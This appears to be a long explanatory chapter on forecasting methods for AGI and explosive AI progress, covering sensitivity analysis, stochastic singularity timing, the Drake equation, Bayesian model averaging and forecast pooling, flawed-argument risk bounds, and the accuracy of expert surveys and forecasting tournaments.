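Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the answer. Tadepalli scores each draw 1 if an explosion happens and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of these scores is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. If learning the exact value of one input while the other five stay uncertain would reduce the variance to 0.14 on average, that input accounts for about 45% of the uncertainty.

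| What someone learns exactly | Share of the uncertainty it removes |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Growth in research effort (g) | 11% |
| How work thins out as tasks get longer (k) | 2% |
| How well tasks make up for one another (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons (h) | about 0% |
| All five inputs other than efficiency growth | 24% |

Efficiency growth matters more than the other five inputs together. Learning efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning only the other five would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% requires learning both, because it depends on how the inputs combine. For example, 1.2 efficiency doublings a year are enough if research effort doubles once a year, but not if it doubles 1.5 times a year.

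Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, 0% led to an explosion, because research effort almost always grew faster. Among the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, 85% did. Efficiency growth in that group was above the whole range for research effort, so only an unmet capability condition could prevent an explosion.

Another measurement of time horizons would add almost nothing to the answer here, although forecasters discuss that trend more than any other. The capability condition usually holds by a wide margin, and METR has already measured horizon growth fairly well. It would be more useful for an AI company to fix a set of tasks and record every few months how much computing power its systems need to reach the same score on them. If these records showed efficiency doubling twice a year, the share of draws with an explosion would rise from 49% to 85%, and if they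 showed it doubling once a year, the share would fall to about 13%.

The main current estimate of this input comes from the prices of models with public weights, on a single science test. Cunningham and colleagues also list efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that the companies could help resolve. The uncertainty may be even greater than the simulation assumes. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A factor of 60 is 5.9 doublings, twice the top of Tadepalli's range. However, these estimates concern the cost of training AI, while the model uses the cost of running it.

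A sensitivity analysis will also make an input look unimportant if the model gives it too narrow a range, and an input that the model leaves out will appear to have no effect. Computing power for experiments is missing from the table because the model omits it, so its absence isn't evidence that researchers should stop studying it.

### A certain explosion with an infinite average wait

Uncertainty about the growth exponent, λ − β, can leave open whether an explosion happens at all, as well as its date. Li and colleagues studied a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the next one tends to arrive sooner when the AI is more capable. The exponent determines how strongly capability speeds up the arrivals. As in the version without randomness, capability is certain to reach infinity in a finite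 time if the exponent is above zero (r above 1), and never does if it is zero or below.

Luck therefore affects only the date, and its effect is larger when progress comes in a few big steps. Every row of the table uses an exponent of 0.39, the central value in Chan and colleagues, and the same initial pace of progress.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the singularity | Range that covers 90% of cases |
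|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

When the improvements are very small, luck averages out and the time is simply

T = 1 / (exponent × 0.154 per month)

where 0.154 is the growth rate at the start, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. An exponent of 0.39 gives 17 months. An exponent of 0.04 gives 162 months, or more than 13 years, and 0.004 gives 135 years. All three lead to an explosion.

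Suppose a forecaster is sure the exponent is above zero and thinks every value up to 0.4 is equally likely. She can find the average wait by repeatedly halving the range.

| Exponent | Probability | Average wait in this band | Probability × wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1/2 | 22.5 months | 11.25 months |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1/4 | 45 months | 11.25 months |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1/8 | 90 months | 11.25 months |
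| 0.025 to 0.05 | 1/16 | 180 months | 11.25 months |

Each band is half as likely as the one above it, but the wait is twice as long, so each adds 11.25 months to the average. There are infinitely many bands, so the average wait is infinite, although the median is only about 32 months. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite for any smooth distribution that gives some weight to exponents right next to zero.

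Li and colleagues also work through an example with a published 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. Fitting a log-normal distribution to it gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If r exceeds 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. If the exponent were known to be exactly 0.39 and each improvement doubled capability, the formula for random timing would give only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of waiting more than five years. Nearly all the very long waits therefore come from uncertainty about the exponent. They present these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts.

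A forecaster in this position should report a median and a few other percentiles, because the average wait depends on exponents that no measurement could distinguish from zero. The longest waits also depend on computing hardware staying fixed for decades, which nobody expects.

### When best guesses are multiplied

Averages and typical values also separate when a model multiplies several uncertain numbers. The best-known case is the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect:

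N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. L is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts. People usually use a single best guess for each factor and often get a large number. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers have found no other civilisations if the number is so large.

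Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from ignoring uncertainty. In their simplest example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. On that estimate, the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

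Drawing the nine factors at random instead left the galaxy empty in 21% of draws. An empty galaxy doesn't require an extreme combination of factors. If three of the nine are 0.02 and the rest stay at 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.8. The average across all draws is still 100, but the median is about nine.

The gap between the average and the median answer becomes very large when the inputs span many orders of magnitude. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that a product of independent uncertain factors tends towards a log-normal distribution. The average of such a distribution is 14 times its median if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and about 40,000 times its median if the standard deviation is two.

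Sandberg and colleagues used input ranges meant to reflect current science and found a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations and a median of 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 52%. Those numbers all come from one distribution, so "we should expect millions" and "we are probably alone" can both be accurate summaries of it.

Most of this result comes from the range Sandberg and colleagues chose for the rate at which life begins. Nobody knows this rate, and they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude hardly changes their conclusion, because the distribution still includes extremely low rates. But if the rate were known to equal their median, their other ranges would leave only about a 12% chance that N is below 1. A wide range is more honest than a single guess, but its width is also an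 assumption and can determine the answer.

The distribution of Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI has a similar shape. Her evolution anchor has 10% of the weight and a median of 10⁴¹ operations, which alone makes the average requirement at least 5 × 10³⁹ operations. That is more than 100,000 times the median of her medium-horizon anchor. Cotra avoided relying on this average by keeping the whole distribution and reporting the median date.

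In the nine-factor example, multiplying best guesses gives the right probability for a single star, one in a billion, as long as the uncertainties are independent. It fails for the galaxy because the same nine unknown numbers apply to every star, so if civilisations are rare around one star, they are rare around all of them. Carlsmith's six steps towards a catastrophe concern only one world, so doubt about each of his probabilities would leave the 5% unchanged unless the doubts were linked, as in the earlier case of the easy and hard worlds.

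## How should rival models be combined, and what if all of them are wrong?

A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty about a model's inputs but not about the model itself. The marathon runner has two models. In one, she holds her pace, and every half-marathon time in her range gives a finish within 4:10. In the other, she takes a quarter longer over each kilometre after the 30th, and only about 16% of those times do.

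Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to combine the two. She gives each model a prior probability of being right, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what she has observed since, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

weight of a model = prior × P(evidence | model) / (sum of prior × P(evidence | model) over all the models)

Her forecast is then the weighted average of the models' forecasts. If she starts with equal weights, it is 58%. Suppose she then tires badly on a long training run, which had a 20% chance if she is a steady runner and a 60% chance if she is one who slows down. The weights become 1/4 and 3/4, and her forecast falls to 37%.

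### The possibility that AGI is impossible

Davidson used this method to allow for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave this a 20% chance and put the other 80% on Laplace's rule. If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure are certain. Laplace's rule gives them a probability of only 1/65, because it starts by expecting quick success. By the end of 2020 the products are

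impossible: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Laplace's rule: 0.8 × 1/65 ≈ 0.0123

so the weight on "impossible" is 0.2/0.2123, or 94%. Laplace's rule alone gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it now has only 6% of the weight, and the combined forecast is about 1%. (Davidson has quoted 92% and 1.6% for this example, but his formula gives 94% and 1.1%.)

The next table also starts with 20% on "impossible" but varies the other model. The top row and the second column follow from the formula, and the other figures come from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy.

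| First-trial probability in the other model | Chance it gave to 64 failures | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, other model alone | AGI by 2036, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

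The most optimistic model and the most pessimistic one give nearly the same forecast when each is combined with the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule fits the record so badly that this hypothesis takes almost all of the weight. Davidson found it implausible that 64 years of failure should make anyone so sure that AGI is impossible, and treated this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

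More years of failure can only raise the weight on "impossible", since that model always gives failure a probability of 1. The calculation leaves out progress in AI, which can lower that weight.

### Why the priors still matter

A single run of failures barely changes the relative weights of models that all predicted it fairly well. A forecaster who starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 has weights of 39% and 61% after 64 failures. The change in weights lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

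The starting weights matter even when the evidence strongly favours one model. If the forecaster in the first example had given "impossible" a starting weight of 1% instead of 20%, its weight would have risen to 40%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 12% instead of 1%. For his own forecast of 8%, Davidson set the starting weights by intuition, with 10% on "impossible" and 30% on each of his three definitions of a trial.

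A model's weight also depends on the priors inside it. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of an unknown number that the data place between −1 and 1. Suppose one model's prior has a spread of 10 and another's has a spread of 1,000. Both priors are almost flat between −1 and 1, so the models make nearly the same forecasts. But the second model gets about a hundredth of the first's weight, because its prior spread probability over a much wider range of values that turned out to be wrong.

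### Averaging 1%, 10% and 60%

Models of AGI often rely on different kinds of evidence, so a forecaster may be unable to calculate how well each predicted the same data. That leaves only their answers to combine. Suppose three models put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 1%, 10% and 60%. The arithmetic mean is

(1% + 10% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 24%

Another popular rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2, so

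(1/99 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.119

which is a probability of 0.119/1.119, or 11%.

| Rule | Forecasts of 1%, 10%, 60% | If the 1% were 0.01% | If the 60% model appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24% | 23% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 11% | 2.5% | 18% |

The arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities is exactly right when one of the models is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates this with a question about "Cambridge". The probability of a yes is 30% if the question is about the English city and 80% if it is about the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 57%.

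Arithmetic means of probabilities also add up to 100% across all the possible outcomes, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. Suppose three models each divide the future into AGI by 2035, AGI later, and no AGI ever. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster can rescale the numbers to reach 100%, but then the chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 33.3% only because the forecast included the other outcomes.

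Supporters of the geometric mean point out that when new evidence multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, the forecasts can be updated before or after averaging with the same result. Suppose an AI passes the test of office work from the earlier example, which doubles the odds of AGI by 2035 in all three models. The forecasts rise to 2%, 18% and 75%, and their arithmetic mean is 32%. But averaging first gives 24%, and doubling those odds gives 38%. With the geometric mean, the answer is 19% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a general version of this result in *Geometric Pooling*.

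The arithmetic mean can avoid the inconsistency if its weights change with the evidence. The pass had a probability of 48% under the 60% model, 33% under the 10% model and 30% under the 1% model. Bayesian model averaging would therefore raise the weight of the 60% model from 33% to 43%, and the forecast would be 38% whether the forecaster averaged before or after updating. The inconsistency is therefore mainly an argument against keeping the weights equal after evidence has arrived.

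The rules also treat extreme forecasts differently. If the lowest forecast falls from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, even though the model's author may have had good reasons for the change. The geometric mean falls to 2.5%, which is a problem if the author made a mistake. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122. But each of those questions had dozens of human forecasts, and the result may not hold for a handful of models of AGI.

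Both means can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both reach 80%. Each person's evidence favors the event by 4 to 1, so the combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Either mean would still give 80%. *Tell Me Why* (2025) cites research showing that averages of forecasts are underconfident in such cases.

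Multiplying the odds requires knowing the forecasters' shared prior, because each forecast already includes it. For three forecasts, the combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the square of the prior odds. With a shared prior of 10%, forecasts of 1%, 10% and 60% combine to 12%, but with a prior of 4% they combine to 49%, because the 60% forecast then reflects much stronger evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) reduces each forecast's influence to allow for an unknown prior and overlapping evidence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) estimates how much influence each forecaster should have from past forecasts, but no such record exists for AGI.

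The arithmetic mean seems the better default for models with incompatible assumptions, such as Hanson's separate growth modes and Roodman's single accelerating curve. The geometric mean is more suitable for a panel of people who have each considered all the evidence. Averaging Davidson's updated prior of 2.6% with a forecast based on time horizons would be a mistake under either rule, because it would treat his decision to leave out progress in AI as a reason to doubt that progress. (Someone who finds every pooling rule arbitrary can also report the whole range, from 1% to 60%.)

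### Counting one model twice

In the last column of the table, a second team has published a near-copy of the 60% model. This adds no evidence about AGI, but it raises the arithmetic mean from 24% to 33% and the geometric mean from 11% to 18%.

Bayesian model averaging has the same weakness if every model on the list gets an equal prior. Yao and colleagues note that adding an exact duplicate of a model doubles that model's prior. The forecaster can easily fix this for exact copies by grouping them into a family, giving the family one prior, and dividing it among the members.

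Most models of AGI are only partly independent of one another. For example, the same people chose the inputs for all three of the AI Futures Project's methods. Many other forecasts use METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's tasks would affect them all.

A forecaster can sometimes calculate the effect of a shared assumption. Suppose two arguments for AGI by 2035 both need the time-horizon trend to continue, which has a 50% chance. Each also needs one assumption of its own, with an 80% chance. Each argument is then 40% likely to be sound. If they were independent, the chance that at least one is sound would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. But both fail if the trend stops, so the correct figure is

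0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 48%

Tammet and colleagues show that with three or more such arguments, combining the final probabilities in pairs can't recover the right answer. The forecaster has to list the assumptions each argument uses. People who publish AI forecasts could make this easier by including such lists.

### When the true model is missing

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models on the list is true. Suppose a bus is 3.4 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. A passenger considers eight models, in which the average delay is one minute, two minutes, and so on up to eight. None of the models is true, but the three-minute model is closest. (The numbers are from an example by Yao and colleagues.)

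After n buses, the odds in favour of three minutes over four are typically about e^(0.1n) to 1, which is 2.7 to 1 after ten buses and about 22,000 to 1 after a hundred. As more buses arrive, the passenger becomes almost certain of a wrong model. A mixture of the three-minute and four-minute models would have predicted the buses better, but the method gives the four-minute model almost no weight.

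Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking, which looks for the mixture that predicts best. It leaves out one observation at a time, asks each model to predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights w that maximise

(1/n) × Σ log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the models gave to the missing observation. Stacking would keep both bus models, and an exact duplicate wouldn't change its forecast. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses it to combine statistical models written by an AI, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

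Stacking needs data in which the event sometimes happens, so it would fail completely for AGI. Every observation so far is a year without AGI, and a model in which AGI is impossible assigns each of them a probability of 1. Stacking would therefore put all the weight on that model and give AGI no chance.

Some statisticians see a contradiction in giving a prior probability to a model they know is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes Edward George's reply that averaging can still improve predictions, since a mixture can come closer to the truth than any model in it. His argument is reasonable for buses, where the truth lies between two of the models. Averaging helps less if every model leaves out the same thing. For example, any average of accelerating population curves would have missed the fall in birth rates.

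A forecaster can add "none of these" to the list of models, as Cotra did when she put 10% on a requirement larger than any of her anchors. Suppose the three models with a mean of 24% share 80% of the weight and "none of these" gets 20%. If AGI by 2035 has a 5% chance under "none of these", the combined forecast is 20%. If it has a 50% chance, the combined forecast is 29%. But "none of these" makes no definite predictions, so no one can calculate how well it fitted the evidence, and forecasters have to use judgement to set both its weight and its forecast.

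### The chance that an argument is flawed

The same problem is most serious when a calculation produces a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

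P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of the catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. The term would be the same if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

Readers need two extra numbers, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion.

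| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

Error rates in research and medicine give a rough idea of how likely an analysis is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors should be higher. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Longer arguments also have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in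 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it is. Their example uses 1 in 1,000 for this risk instead of 1%, which gives a final answer of one in a million. In principle, the risk if the argument is flawed should be whatever a reader would believe without the argument. For a new particle collider, estimating it means choosing a reference class again. Using previous physics experiments, none of which destroyed the Earth, would give a very low number, but experiments worrying enough to need a safety report form a much smaller class.

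A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the reasoning and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. If most flaws leave the conclusion standing, as this one did, 1% is much too high.

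The formula is therefore more useful for discrediting an estimate of one in a billion than for justifying one of 1 in 100,000. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability and made a stronger case by offering three arguments, each a backup for the one before. Such black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. If that argument fails too and the black holes are dangerous, dense stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for ages should have disappeared,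 but they haven't. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

### Two bombs and a reactor study

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Colleagues calculated that it couldn't, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated in detail that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. They warned that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and called for more work.

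About 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then have not ignited it. That agrees with the calculation, but nobody would have survived to record the opposite result. Better knowledge of the nuclear reactions involved supports the calculation more strongly.

On 1 March 1954, designers from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had treated the heavier one, lithium-7, as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fed the fusion. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

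A mistake like this could have ruined the 1946 calculation, which also depended on knowing which reactions mattered. Here, careful experts with a great deal at stake left out a reaction, and their range for the yield didn't help because it covered only the reactions in their model. But the error only roughly doubled the yield, and most errors in the 1946 calculation would also have been far too small to change its conclusion that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

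The third case allows a better test because reactors have been running for decades. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team split possible accidents into chains of failures and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each chain. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. Six months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

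| Reactors counted | Rough years of operation | Meltdown accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | Accidents that happened | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 500 | 0.025 | 1 | 2.5% |
| United States, to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, to 2026 | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The study looks worst in the first row, but that count ends just after an accident, which exaggerates the failure. The second row is the fairest test because the study covered American reactors, and one accident is compatible with its estimate. The third row adds Chernobyl, which had a very different design, and Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the back-up power and three reactors melted down. Multiplying separate probabilities doesn't account for linked failures like those at Fukushima.

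A reader in 1975 could have applied the formula of Ord and colleagues. Assuming a 10% chance that the study was flawed, and a meltdown risk of 1 in 1,000 per year if it was, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 7,000 per year. That is very close to the worldwide rate since then, which is three accidents in 20,000 years of reactor operation. But a 1% chance of a flaw, which gives about 1 in 17,000, would have seemed just as reasonable, and nothing available in 1975 could have settled which to use.

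These three cases can't show how often arguments are flawed in general, because two of them are famous for what went wrong. A fair estimate would require someone to list risk calculations before knowing how they turned out.

### Very high and very low forecasts of AGI

For a model of AGI, 1 in 1,000 is far too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Cotra's model was far off on algorithmic progress, and the AI 2027 team accidentally left diminishing returns out of one of their models. A forecaster might think a model has an even chance of being basically sound and, if it isn't, put the probability of AGI by 2035 somewhere between 10% and 40%.

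| Model's forecast | Forecast after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% to 20% |
| 25% | 18% to 33% |
| 99% | 55% to 70% |

The middle forecast changes little, but the very low and very high ones change a lot. A model's output of 0.1% therefore can't justify a credence of 0.1% by itself. Anyone defending that credence also has to explain why AGI would be very unlikely even if the model were wrong.

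## How reliable are experts and forecasters when asked for the number directly?

The marathon runner could also skip the models and ask her coach, who has trained hundreds of beginners. He says she has a 60% chance of finishing within 4:10. He may have compared her with other runners or pictured her tiring on the last hill, but he reports only the number.

Asking experts directly for a probability, known as direct elicitation, takes a few minutes and lets them use knowledge they have never written down. But nobody else can see which reference classes or models an expert used, or whether a hundred experts all relied on the same one. Outsiders can only check whether the answers are consistent with one another and how accurate the same people's other forecasts were.

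### One survey, two dates

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part.

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told people to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. (Both standards are higher than AGI in Davidson's sense, since they include physical work.)

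The combined answers gave an even chance of machines that are better than humans at every task by 2047, and of full automation of occupations by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it shouldn't be much later, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

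Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain a 69-year gap only if many respondents thought a long-lasting disruption was fairly likely. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a specific job, such as surgery, may give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in general.

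In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that respondents may have associated occupations with physical work or, despite the instructions, given the date when employers would actually replace their staff. The RAND report on AGI forecasting accidentally gives the second suggestion some support, because Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told to ignore. If researchers writing about forecasting methods can read the question that way, busy respondents probably did too.

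Asking for years also led to much earlier forecasts than asking for probabilities. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

| What the survey asked for | Years from 2023 to an even chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | 17 |
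| Every task, respondents name the probability | 34 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both formats combined | 93 |

Survey respondents also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, which is close to the direct answers about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. This is some reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116, although reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

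New events also change the answers. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But changing "task" to "occupation" in the question shifted the date about five times as much.

Low probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and have thought more about AI, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody has shown that it is small.

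### A panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent numbers. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if they did.

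The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. This definition requires more skill than Davidson's but allows a higher cost.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it did, their median years were 2050 and 2047, respectively. A headline of "AGI by 2050" would omit that condition. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 for experts and by 2047 for superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people's answers.

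| By the end of | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the published median.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the poll opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, within three weeks of the poll opening and before it closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

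Those end-of-year forecasts are close to what METR's older pace of one doubling every 196 days would give, if that pace also holds at an 80% success rate. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. But the median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster only by 2028. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers. The medians alone don't show which, a common problem when forecasters give numbers without a model.

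### Forecasts of AI that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI's results on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

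| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How much this should count against them depends on how independent the four questions were. If they were fully independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models led to all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the average probabilities favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between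 the two, probably nearer the lower one.

Specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This suggests that enthusiasm for their own field explains at least part of the specialists' better result on AI.

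Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

More recent comparisons of AI forecasts have had similar results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. Because they have products to sell and investors to impress, their forecasts may not stay this accurate if progress slows.

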